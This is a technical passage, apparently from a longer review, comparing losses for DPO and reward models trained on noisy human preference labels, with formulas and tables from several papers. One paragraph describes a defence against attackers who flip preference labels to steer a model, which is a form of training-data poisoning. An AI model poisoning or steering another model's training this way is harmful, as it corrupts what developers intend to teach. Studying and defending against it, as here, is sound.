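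Discounting can suppress correct labels. Suppose a reward model has learned a strong preference for long responses, and an attentive rater picks the short response because the long one contains a false claim. If the model gives that label a probability of 0.01, the lapse likelihood treats it as a probable lapse, with less than a tenth of its ordinary weight. The loss can't distinguish this rater from a careless one. DPO starts with π equal to π₀, so p is 0.5 for every pair and all labels have the same weight. Discounting begins only after other labels have moved the model. But a mistake that the model learns early, from a run of bad labels or a spurious pattern, becomes harder to correct.

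### Why smoothing also caps correct labels

The smoothed loss on a single label is lowest when p = 1 − ε. Above that value the weight is negative, so training pushes the gap back down even if the label is right. This caps the gap at log( (1 − ε)/ε ), which is 2.9 for ε = 0.05, 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and 1.4 for ε = 0.2. More correct labels don't raise the cap, so the learned gap is too small for a clear pair with a true gap of 5.

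Flips shrink the gaps, and smoothing shrinks them further. The table shows the gaps a fully flexible model learns from unlimited labels with 5% flips when each robust loss uses the correct ε.

| True gap | Ordinary loss | Smoothed loss | Unbiased loss or lapse likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.44 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.82 | 2.19 | 5 |

Liang and colleagues remark that smoothing is fully tolerant of noise only at ε = 0.5. This tolerance is of little use, because at ε = 0.5 the smoothed loss is lowest at p = 0.5 for every pair, and the labels, flipped or not, no longer affect the result.

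Smoothing is useful when data is limited. With one label per pair, the ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so a large model can keep widening the gap on a flipped label it has memorised. Smoothing stops the gap from growing past the cap. The unbiased loss keeps pushing the gap wider, because at ε = 0.1 the weight never drops below 0.125 and the loss on a memorised label has no lower limit. A developer who uses it therefore relies more on regularisation or early stopping. The lapse likelihood falls between the two, since its loss can't go below −log(1 − ε) and its push to widen a memorised gap fades as the gap grows.

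Chowdhury and colleagues call the lapse likelihood biased as well, since its average over flips differs from the clean loss. That bias concerns the loss's value, but training depends on where the loss is lowest. Xu and colleagues prove that, with the correct flip probabilities, the lapse likelihood on flipped labels and the ordinary loss on clean labels have the same minimiser. The guarantee holds if the model can represent the true preference probabilities. If it can't, the two minimisers may differ, whereas the unbiased loss has the same average as the clean loss at every parameter setting. This favours the unbiased loss, since no reward model represents raters' preferences perfectly.

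### The price of being right on average

Suppose a model gives the better response a probability of 0.99 and the flip rate ε is 0.1. The ordinary loss on a clean label is 0.01. The unbiased loss is −0.56 if the label is correct and 5.18 if it is flipped, which averages to 0.01 when weighted by the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. But a small batch may contain no flipped labels or several, so its average can be far from 0.01.

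Chowdhury and colleagues give a formula for this variance. For a fitted gap in favour of the better response, it works out as

variance = ε(1 − ε) × gap² / (1 − 2ε)².

At a gap of 5, the standard deviation of the loss is 1.9 with 10% flips and 12 with 40% flips. Leaving out the division by 1 − 2ε doesn't move the minimum, and it keeps the variance bounded if the gaps are bounded. But it also multiplies the average loss by 1 − 2ε, so the noise stays just as large relative to the signal.

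In the earlier example of a rater with a 10% lapse rate, the true slope was 1 and the ordinary loss gave 0.69. With many labels, smoothing gives 0.54, while the unbiased loss and the lapse likelihood both give 1. But the unbiased loss needs about 1.8 times as many labels as the lapse likelihood to estimate the slope with the same precision. Most of its extra variance comes from flipped labels on the clearest pairs, to which the lapse likelihood gives little weight.

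### What the theorem guarantees

Chowdhury and colleagues bound the error of a policy, that is, a language model in training, when the trainer uses the unbiased loss. With d parameters and n labels, the distance between the learned parameters and the right ones is, with high probability, at most of the order of

1 / ( γβ(1 − 2ε) ) × √(d/n).

Here β is the DPO constant, and γ is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest gap the policy can express. If that gap is 5, γ is 0.0066, which contributes a factor of about 150 to the bound. Flips affect the bound only through 1 − 2ε. A flip rate of 10% multiplies the bound by 1.25, and offsetting that takes 1.6 times as many labels. A flip rate of 40% multiplies it by 5, which takes 25 times as many labels to offset. These label multiples are the same as for detecting a majority on a close pair.

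A second result turns this into a bound on how much less reward the policy earns than the best possible policy. It assumes a log-linear policy, in which a weighted sum of fixed features determines the probability of each response, similar to training only the last layer of a language model. It also assumes that the starting model's responses vary enough to cover all the features. For a neural network whose features change in training, part of the bound on parameter error does not shrink, however many labels there are.

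The theorem's other conditions matter just as much to someone with real labels. Raters' intended choices must follow Bradley-Terry, flips must occur at random at a single rate below one half, and the trainer must know that rate. The theorem also describes the minimum of the loss, and developers often stop training before reaching it. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li analyse DPO and related losses when training stops after a finite number of steps, and describe how generalisation declines as the noise rate rises. An upper bound on the error of one loss doesn't show that another loss does worse, so comparing them requires experiments.

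### Experiments by the authors of the unbiased loss

In the first experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. The model wrote four continuations of each opening, which made six pairs, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They kept 12,000 pairs in which the two rewards differed by more than 0.1, used 10,000 for training and flipped each label with 40% probability.

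| Training method | Clean labels | Ordinary loss, 40% flips | Smoothed loss, 40% flips | Unbiased loss, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The figures are average rewards. With DPO, the unbiased loss brought the reward back to its level without flips, while smoothing lowered it slightly further. With a separate reward model, smoothing recovered some of the lost reward and the unbiased loss recovered most of it. The standard deviations in the DPO row, 0.32 for the ordinary loss and 0.37 for smoothing, are what one would expect if most reviews scored close to 1 and the rest (12% and 17%, respectively) scored close to 0. So the flips seem to have made the model fail completely on some reviews, without making the others less positive.

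This test suits the unbiased loss unusually well. The researchers flipped the labels themselves, so they knew the true ε. The clean labels always favoured the response with the higher reward and contained no logistic noise, so very large gaps were correct for every pair. A flip rate of 40% corresponds to a lapse rate of 80%, far higher than the agreement figures for preference data suggest.

The second experiment used Anthropic's HH data without any added flips. Because the true flip rate was unknown, Chowdhury and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 with the unbiased loss, measured accuracy on part of the test set and chose 0.1. They then used the same value for smoothing. The next table shows the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses, given as the improvement over the starting model.

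| Model | Ordinary DPO | Smoothed, ε = 0.1 | Unbiased, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

The order is the same for both models, although different language models judged the responses. Smoothing may have done worse because its ε was chosen for the competing method. The best ε was the lowest one tested, so a lower value might have worked better.

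### Comparisons by the authors of rival methods

Liang and colleagues compared the losses on two models and three datasets while testing their own method, ROPO. GPT-4 judged the responses. The win rates, averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset, follow a fairly simple pattern.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Smoothed | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
| 20% | 59.3% | 55.9% | 60.5% |
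| 40% | 55.3% | 52.6% | 59.0% |

With no added flips, the unbiased loss did worse than ordinary DPO in all six combinations. With 20% flips, each did better in three, and with 40% the unbiased loss did better in all six. This is roughly what one would expect from a correction that reduces bias but increases variance. Smoothing did worse than ordinary DPO at every flip rate on Mistral-7B, but usually did better on Llama-2-7B when flips were added.

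Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the most recent comparison in *CompassDPO*, which also proposes a rival method. They trained Pythia-2.8B on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset whose labels mark the safer response, and flipped up to 30% of the labels. The win rate is the share of prompts for which GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, found the model's response safer than the dataset's chosen one.

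| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Smoothed | Unbiased | CompassDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.2% | 45.3% | 46.5% | 59.9% |
| 10% | 45.1% | 44.4% | 46.3% | 58.2% |
| 20% | 43.2% | 43.9% | 44.1% | 56.5% |
| 30% | 41.8% | 42.7% | 43.0% | 55.1% |

The differences between the first three columns are too small to rank the losses. With about 3,000 test pairs, each win rate has a margin of error of nearly two points, and ordinary DPO apparently improved when a tenth of its labels were flipped. The untrained model had a win rate of 40.2%. With 30% of labels flipped, ordinary DPO, smoothing and the unbiased loss each lost 50% to 60% of their gain over the untrained model, and CompassDPO lost about a quarter.

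The comparison probably favors CompassDPO, because Liu and colleagues tuned their own method on this model and dataset but ran each rival with the settings its original paper recommends. As a result, ε may not have been adjusted to the injected flip rate. Like the lapse likelihood, CompassDPO discounts labels that the model strongly contradicts. It mixes in the reversed label for those pairs and softly caps the largest losses in each batch. Capping alone accounted for more of the gain than mixing did. These results give some indirect support for discounting contradicted labels. But CompassDPO was already almost 16 points ahead of ordinary DPO with no added flips, so most of its advantage has little to do with flipped labels, unless the original labels were very noisy.

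On three larger models, again without added flips, the losses came much further apart.

| Model | Ordinary DPO | Smoothed | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7% | 72.9% | 81.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.2% | 59.5% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.8% | 67.7% | 82.7% |

The unbiased loss may have done better because it trained the model further, an explanation that fits the results as well as the idea that it corrected many wrong labels in the dataset. All the methods trained for a single pass at the same learning rate, and the unbiased loss gives every label more weight, right or wrong. If ε was 0.1, it moved the model 25% faster than ordinary DPO at the start, while smoothing moved it 20% more slowly, and the differences widened as p rose. Liang and colleagues, who found the unbiased loss slightly harmful on unflipped labels, trained for up to three passes on at least one dataset. Running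 ordinary DPO for longer, or at a higher learning rate, would show how much of the gain comes from correcting for noise.

None of these comparisons includes the lapse likelihood with a single flip rate. The arithmetic is a reason to prefer it, but the case for using it with language models is still mostly theoretical.

### Choosing ε

The best source for ε is a set of clear pairs with known answers. If logistic noise alone would produce an error rate of e₀ on these pairs and the raters' actual error rate is e, then

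ε = (e − e₀) / (1 − 2e₀).

If raters get 12 of 200 such pairs wrong and the gap is 5, then e is 6%, e₀ is 0.7% and ε is 5.4%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 10%. A developer who has already estimated a lapse rate from a fitted choice curve only needs to halve it to get ε.

Repeats work too, even if nobody knows the right answers. On a pair so clear that only flips cause errors, a rater gives two different labels with probability D = 2ε(1 − ε), so

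ε = ( 1 − √(1 − 2D) ) / 2.

If raters contradict themselves on 9.5% of clear pairs when those pairs are repeated, ε is 5%. On ordinary pairs, logistic noise also causes contradictions, so the formula gives only an upper limit on ε. For instance, if raters agree with themselves 73% of the time, the upper limit is 16%.

In either case, ε should match the flip rate in the labels the developer will train on. If the developer discards all labels from raters who fail the checks, ε has to be estimated from the remaining raters, preferably on pairs that weren't used to decide whom to drop. Otherwise the loss corrects for lapses that are no longer in the data.

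Chowdhury and colleagues tuned ε for HH by accuracy on held-out labels. This is a reasonable way to choose a training setting, but it doesn't measure the flip rate. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and ε mainly affects the size of the gap between the two scores. The ε with the best accuracy may also compensate for something unrelated, such as too low a learning rate.

Liang and colleagues object that the unbiased loss tolerates noise only when ε exactly equals the true flip rate. This is strictly true, but some errors in ε matter much more than others. The table shows the gaps learned with the unbiased loss or the lapse likelihood when the true flip rate is 5%, again with unlimited labels and a fully flexible model.

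| True gap | ε set to 0 | ε set to 0.025 | ε set to 0.05 | ε set to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.82 | 2 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 2.82 | 3.39 | 5 | grows without limit |

An ε that is too low leaves some of the shrinkage in place, which is still better than no correction. An ε that is too high exaggerates the gaps, because the clearest pairs then have fewer wrong labels than ε implies, and no finite gap can fit them. The push towards a larger gap fades as p approaches 1 under the lapse likelihood, but not under the unbiased loss, where only regularisation or the end of training stops the gap from growing. With smoothing, an ε that is too high shrinks the gaps instead, because it lowers the cap on every pair.

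A value from the lower half of the interval therefore makes sense for the unbiased loss and the lapse likelihood. In the example with 200 clear pairs, that would be between 3% and 5%.

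## Losses for flip rates that vary or are unknown

A single flip rate describes raters poorly when they make more mistakes on long responses, when one of them never reads the responses, or when they tire in the afternoon. Some losses instead estimate errors for each label, pair or rater, while others give little weight to labels that strongly conflict with the trained model's predictions. Most of these losses use the model's predictions to assess the labels it is trained on, so errors in those predictions can affect which labels it learns from next.

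### A correction for each label

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a separate correction δ to the reward gap of every label. The probability of the recorded choice becomes

p = σ(gap + δ),

where the gap is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. A large positive δ accounts for a wrong label without changing the rewards. Unlimited corrections could explain away every label, so each has a price, c|δ|, with c between 0 and 1:

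loss = −log σ(gap + δ) + c|δ|.

Training alternates between two steps. The first holds the reward model fixed and sets each correction to its best value,

δ = max( log(1/c − 1) − gap, 0 ).

The second updates the reward model by gradient descent using those corrections. The method adds negligible computation and also works with DPO.

In effect, this caps each label's gradient weight at c. When δ is positive, it raises the corrected gap to log(1/c − 1), where the weight is c. All other labels keep their ordinary weight. With c = 0.9, only labels that the model contradicts by more than 2.2 are corrected, and their weight drops only slightly, to 0.9. With c = 0.5, every label that the model contradicts has a weight of 0.5.

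When c is below 0.5, corrections are no longer rare. At c = 0.1, the method corrects every label unless the chosen response already leads by at least 2.2, so at the start of DPO it corrects all of them. The best value of c was below 0.5 in 15 of the 27 robot-control settings that Bukharin and colleagues tested. In those settings, the method can't have been correcting only a few bad labels, at least early in training.

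Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error of the learned rewards is at most on the order of (s + d)/n, where n is the number of labels, s the number of corrupted labels and d the number of prompt-response combinations. If s is no larger than d, corruption doesn't change how quickly the error shrinks. But raters who lapse at a constant rate produce more bad labels as the dataset grows. With 5% flips, s/n stays at 0.05 however many labels the developer collects, so the bound doesn't approach zero.

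The theorem also sets the penalty at a level equivalent to c = 1. At that level, a correction never lowers the loss by more than the penalty it adds, so every δ is zero and the method reduces to ordinary training. The guarantee therefore applies equally to training without corrections, and the evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

Most of those experiments used simulated robots, with labels calculated from the true reward and then corrupted. In the test most relevant to lapses, the researchers reversed the labels on the clearest pairs in each batch. The table shows the reward earned as a share of the reward from training on the true reward.

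| Robot | 6% reversed: ordinary, corrected | 12.5% reversed: ordinary, corrected | 25% reversed: ordinary, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.94, 0.90 | 0.84, 0.87 | 0.09, 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.88, 0.92 | 0.75, 0.82 | 0.21, 0.26 |
| Hopper | 0.19, 0.29 | 0.15, 0.19 | 0.08, 0.16 |

The corrections helped in eight of nine cases, though both methods failed badly when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The comparison also gave the corrections an advantage, because the researchers reported each method at its best-performing settings, and for HalfCheetah and Ant they chose from nine combinations with the ordinary loss and 81 with the corrections.

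They then trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on two sets of human labels without adding any flips. With Claude 3 Sonnet as judge, the win rate over the starting model rose from 59.9% to 64.1% on Anthropic's HH data and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. With 800 test prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. Dropout, a common regularisation method unrelated to flips, raised the HH figure to 61.9% but lowered the summary figure.

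The method gave a positive correction to 1.2% of the HH labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. These shares depend on c, so they aren't estimates of the flip rate. Claude agreed with the corrected labels less often than with the others, which suggests that the corrected labels included more mistakes.

### Predicting the flip rate from the pair

Xu and colleagues use the lapse likelihood from the previous section but let the flip rate ε depend on the pair. A small logistic model predicts ε from three kinds of feature:

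- **Length:** the average length of the two responses and the difference between them.
- **Perplexity:** how predictable the language model finds each response. Hard-to-read text tends to be less predictable.
- **Margin:** the average of the two DPO rewards and the size of the gap between them.

None of these features depends on which response the rater chose. Training starts with a warm-up that fits the flip model using what the language model has learned early on. It then alternates between the two models, for example with 20 batches for the flip model followed by 50 for the language model. In a test with 20% flips, the warm-up raised accuracy from between 77% and 85% to between 97% and 99%.

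The main experiments trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on two datasets with added label flips. The table shows how often the trained model's implicit reward was higher for the chosen response, based on unaltered test labels.

| Dataset and loss | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| UltraFeedback, predicted ε | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |
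| HH_Golden, ordinary DPO | 98.9% | 83.5% | 58.6% |
| HH_Golden, predicted ε | 99.6% | 98.1% | 98.8% |

The recovery is almost complete, but the added errors were unusually easy to find and far more predictable than careless clicks. A threshold rule based on a logistic model of the pair's features reversed the labels. The flip model being tested was also logistic and used the length features, so it only had to learn which kinds of pair had reversed labels.

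The gains in the quality of generated text were less consistent. With 40% of labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate was 68.5%, against 56.1% for the best rival method. But Pythia-1B's win rate on UltraFeedback was 69.8%, against 67.3% for the best rival method and 64.4% for ordinary DPO, whose accuracy had fallen almost to chance.

Labels alone can't separate flips from small reward gaps, much as they can't separate reward from attention in Xing's model. A 60% majority fits a reward gap of 0.4 with no flips just as well as a gap of 5 with 40% flips. The paper's proofs don't resolve this because each assumes something that isn't available when training starts. The guarantee mentioned in the previous section assumes correct flip probabilities, and the proof that the flip model converges quickly assumes correct preferences.

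A predicted ε above 0.5 is particularly risky because it makes the loss reverse the label. Xu and colleagues present this as self-correction, and it suits their experiments, where the added errors reversed nearly every label on certain pairs. Coin-toss lapses never push ε above 0.5, so a developer worried about ordinary carelessness can cap the prediction there. With the cap, the loss can ignore a label but can't reverse it.

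### Discounting labels that the model contradicts

Other losses don't estimate a flip rate at all. ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, adds a second term to the ordinary loss:

loss = −log p + α(1 − p),

multiplied by a constant that keeps the largest gradient weight at 1. The main experiments set α to 14. The new term can't exceed α, however strongly the model contradicts a label, so its pull fades on the most contradicted ones.

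Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, get a similar effect by reweighting the dataset. They found that lowering DPO's β could make up for a poor starting model but not for 40% flipped labels. Their loss, Dr. DPO, is

loss = −τ log( average of p^(1/τ) ),

where τ is a positive constant (β′ in the paper) and the average runs over the labels. Each label's ordinary gradient is multiplied by p^(1/τ) and divided by that average, so a label to which the model gives a low probability counts for less. A small τ makes the discount steeper, and a very large one restores ordinary DPO.

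The formula puts more weight on labels to which the model already assigns a higher probability. This is a sensible response to random flips if the model is mostly right. The paper describes the method as optimising against the worst case, but weighting the labels this way does the opposite.

The next table shows how hard a label pulls under each loss, relative to a label on a pair that the model considers even.

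| Model's probability for the recorded choice | Ordinary | Corrections, c = 0.5 | ROPO's loss, α = 14 | Dr. DPO, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Hölder-DPO, proposed in 2025, is another loss designed so that a label's influence fades as the model contradicts it more strongly.

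The developer does not need to know ε for any of this, but the learned gaps no longer match Bradley-Terry. The table below gives the gaps that a fully flexible model would learn from unlimited labels with 5% flips.

| True gap | Ordinary | Corrections, c = 0.5 | ROPO's loss, α = 14 | Dr. DPO, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.35 | 3.07 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 2.27 | 4.18 | 3.36 |
| 5 | 2.82 | 3.49 | 5.47 | 5.65 |

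ROPO's loss comes close to the right gap on the clear pair but triples the gap on the close one. With τ = 2, Dr. DPO doubles the gap that the ordinary loss would learn, and with τ at 1 or below, the gap grows without limit. These losses discount minority labels on close pairs as mistakes, even though such labels are expected under the Bradley-Terry model.

Liang and colleagues prove that flips don't change the optimum of the term they add to the loss if fewer than half the labels are flipped, because that optimum gives the majority's choice a probability of 1 on every pair, whether the majority was 51% or 99%. They keep some of the ordinary loss partly because its less extreme probabilities might avoid discrimination against minorities.

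### Dropping labels altogether

Between rounds of training, ROPO also drops the 20% of labels with the highest loss. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, about 60% of the dropped labels were ones the researchers had flipped, compared with about 34% when they trained with ordinary DPO. If 20% of all the labels had been flipped, dropping that set would reduce the flip rate to 10%, but would also remove a tenth of the unflipped labels.

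ROPO detects flipped labels better because of the model that its loss produces. ROPO's loss and the ordinary loss both rise as p falls, so for any given model they rank the labels in the same order and would drop the same ones. If a model has memorised its flipped labels, it gives them a high p, and neither loss can be used to detect them.

For each dropped pair, ROPO generates new responses to the prompt, treats one of the original responses as better than each new one, and adds the lowest-loss comparison to the data. An ablation with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback separates the effects of the three steps on win rate.

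| Training method | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO's loss | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| With dropping | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| With dropping and new responses | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

Most of ROPO's improvement came from its loss. Averaged over all six combinations of model and dataset, full ROPO's win rate fell only from 74.9% to 73.0% as added flips rose from 0% to 40%, while ordinary DPO's fell by ten points. But ROPO was already almost ten points ahead with no added flips. Liang and colleagues take this lead as a sign that the original labels contain many errors, although the newly generated comparisons could also explain part of it.

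Dropping high-loss labels is an old idea in statistics. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) uses trimmed maximum likelihood, which keeps a fraction 1 − ε of the labels and searches for the subset and parameters that together give the highest likelihood. Trimming can badly distort the learned gap when the data are clean. If every pair has a gap of 1 and no rater lapses, 26.9% of labels favour the worse response. Dropping the 20% of labels with the highest loss removes only labels that favour the worse response, and the learned gap rises from 1 to 2.36.

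Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, trim the data to defend against an attacker who reverses up to K labels to steer the model towards a chosen behaviour. In a log-linear policy, where the model's features are fixed, reversing a label shifts the pair's gradient by a constant amount that depends only on the difference between the two responses' features. A developer can therefore calculate the shift for every pair before training and remove the K pairs with the largest shifts. A softer version reduces their weight instead.

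This defence doesn't select for wrong labels, so it does little against lapses. If 5% of labels are flipped at random, about 5% of the removed labels will be flipped, and the flip rate among the rest will stay about the same. The guarantee against an attacker is also limited. The closed-form bound that Yang and colleagues give on the combined error from trimming and surviving flips is always larger than the worst shift in the average gradient that the attacker could cause with no defence. The actual error can be much smaller, and they say that hard trimming helps most when the attacker concentrates on high-impact pairs.

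### A flip rate for each rater

A dataset that records who gave each label allows a simpler approach. Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2013 for ranking items from crowdsourced comparisons, gives each rater k a separate flip rate εₖ in the flip formula and fits the flip rates and rewards together by maximum likelihood. A rater whose labels usually match the fitted rewards gets a low εₖ. A rater who guesses gets an εₖ near 0.5, so their labels have almost no weight. *Users as Annotators* uses the same idea when it gives each user a separate attentiveness.

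In the earlier pool, nine raters lapse on 5% of labels and the tenth always guesses, so the average flip rate is 7.25%. When the model gives a recorded choice a probability of 0.1, a loss that uses the average rate assigns a 54% chance that the label isn't a lapse, whoever gave it. With separate rates, the chance is zero for the rater who guesses and 79% for a careful rater, whose surprising labels therefore keep more of their influence.

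A rater's flip rate takes many labels to estimate. If every pair has a reward gap of 2 and the rewards are already known, 200 labels from a rater with a 5% flip rate give a margin of error of about 6.6 percentage points. That is easily precise enough to identify a rater who always guesses, but not to distinguish a 5% flip rate from a 10% one. Estimates for raters with few labels need a prior that pulls them towards the average for the pool.

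The model measures agreement with the crowd, so a careful rater whose tastes consistently differ from the majority's will look unreliable. If their εₖ exceeds 0.5, the loss will reverse their labels. Repeated pairs can reveal the mistake. It's safer to cap εₖ at 0.5, as with flip rates predicted from the pair.

### Matching the loss to the failure

| Failure | Loss that fits best | What it requires |
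|---|---|---|
| Rare careless clicks by everyone | Lapse likelihood with one flip rate, or a loss that discounts contradicted labels | A model that is already right about most clear pairs |
| Pairs that are hard to read | Flip rate predicted from the pair | Features that predict errors without predicting quality |
| One unreliable person | Flip rate for each rater | Rater identities and many labels from each person |
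| A tired hour | None of these losses as published | The time and order of every label |

For hard-to-read pairs, even a perfect estimate of ε only keeps flipped labels from distorting the fit, and it recovers little information about which response is better. If raters notice a hidden difference so rarely that ε is 48%, identifying the better response takes 625 times as many labels as it would without flips. The loss effectively drops such pairs by giving them almost no weight.

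None of the losses uses the time of a label, so none adjusts for a rater getting tired. A rater who is careful all morning and careless after four o'clock gets one average flip rate. In principle, a flip model like Xu and colleagues' could easily include the minutes since the rater's last break. If ε rises from 2.5% when a rater is fresh to 10% when they are tired, a label with a model probability of 0.1 has a 79% chance of not being a lapse when the rater is fresh and a 44% chance when they are tired. A model with lasting states, like the one Ashwood and colleagues fitted to data from mice, could also find the careless stretches. But both ideas are hard to try because little public data includes session times.

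### What contradicted labels turn out to be

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, examined why models disagree with some human labels. They scored the HH data with eight reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench and counted how many agreed with each label.

| Reward models that agree with the label | All HH labels | Helpful part | Harmless part |
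|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| 1 to 3 | 18.7% | 14.2% | 30.9% |
| 4 to 7 | 37.2% | 36.6% | 38.7% |
| 8 | 37.1% | 42.4% | 22.3% |

They then drew 40 pairs from each of these four groups. Three people judged every pair again and explained their reasoning, and they could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". The researchers looked for the cause of the problem in three kinds of pairs: those whose label contradicted all eight models and a majority of the new judges, those where the majority called both responses bad, and those from groups in which the new judges often disagreed with each other.

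| Cause | All eight models and the new majority oppose the label | Both responses bad | New judges disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rater made a clear mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Question is a matter of taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both wrong or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

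Unanimous contradiction is therefore a fairly good sign of a mistake. In one such pair, a user asks what to buy their dog for Christmas. The chosen response suggests asking the dog, and the rejected one recommends a bed and toys. The rater may still have read both responses and liked the joke, in which case the label is not a mistake.

The 64% comes from a small sample. The percentages in that column are consistent with 33 cases, 21 of them mistakes, which gives a 95% interval of 47% to 78%. Out of all 40 pairs sampled from the group, 21 mistakes would be 53%. Since the group makes up 7.1% of the HH data, this suggests that about 4% of HH labels are clear mistakes that all eight models contradict. The estimate is rough, partly because the sample took equal numbers from the helpful and harmless parts. It also leaves out mistakes that some of the models share, and includes any made by attentive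 raters.

Disagreement between people is a much less reliable sign of error, since only 2% of such cases came from a clear mistake by the original rater. A developer who drops every label that most of the committee opposes would lose at least a quarter of the data, far more than is in the group where mistakes are known to be common.

The eight models on the committee are also not fully independent. Yeh and colleagues note that such reward models typically learn from datasets like UltraFeedback. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) explains that UltraFeedback's scores came from language models. If those language models were biased towards a certain style, the whole committee could share that bias. Yeh and colleagues report that a model trained on a version of HH cleaned with the help of their findings won or tied 77% of comparisons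 with one trained on the original. GPT-4 judged those comparisons, and it may have some of the same biases.

A model used to judge its own training labels has no outside check. Suppose a fluent response contains a false claim that 70% of raters miss. Ordinary training scores this response 0.85 above the correct one, so the labels from the 30% who noticed have the higher loss. Trimming the fifth of labels on such pairs with the highest loss removes only labels from raters who noticed, and the lead grows to 1.95. Removing another tenth of the original labels leaves only wrong ones. Training the judging model on different labels from the same raters wouldn't help, because 70% of them would still miss the claim.

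The labels that the loss discounts are therefore worth checking by hand. A developer can mix 100 heavily discounted labels with 100 others and ask careful raters to judge the pairs again without seeing the old answers. If the loss is discounting lapses, the raters should reverse many more of the discounted labels than of the others.

### Added flips and natural errors

Researchers who add flips to a dataset know which labels they changed, but their results depend heavily on how well the added flips match the method's assumptions. For example, random flips suit losses that discount contradicted labels, and flips determined by length suit a flip model that uses length. Results on unaltered labels are more relevant to a developer, although nobody knows which of those labels are wrong.

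| Method | Added errors in the paper's own tests | Win rate on unaltered labels, ordinary DPO and new method |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections, Bukharin and colleagues | Three kinds for robots, random flips for text | HH: 59.9%, 64.1%; summaries: 57.7%, 62.1% |
| Predicted ε, Xu and colleagues | Flips determined by the pair's features | UltraFeedback: 67.0%, 66.9%; HH_Golden: 87.0%, 88.7% |
| ROPO, Liang and colleagues | Random flips | Summaries: 63.0%, 79.0% with Mistral-7B; 56.8%, 78.8% with Llama-2-7B |
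| Dr. DPO, tested by Liu and colleagues | None in this comparison | PKU-SafeRLHF, average of four models: 65.7%, 78.2% |

The UltraFeedback row isn't evidence about human lapses, because language models produced its labels. The large gains for Dr. DPO come from the comparison Liu and colleagues used to test CompassDPO. Safer responses score higher in that comparison, so a loss that exaggerates every gap in favour of safety could do well even if all the labels were right.

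These win rates don't show that any method found real lapses. The most direct evidence is Claude's lower agreement with the labels that Bukharin and colleagues' method corrected, and the new human judgements in Yeh and colleagues' study. Those judgements cover 160 pairs and test a committee of reward models rather than a loss. Neither study has data on whether the original rater was tired, distracted or of a different opinion. A better test would use ordinary labels from raters who also judged known-answer pairs throughout their sessions, and check whether the loss discounts more labels from the periods when they got those pairs wrong.
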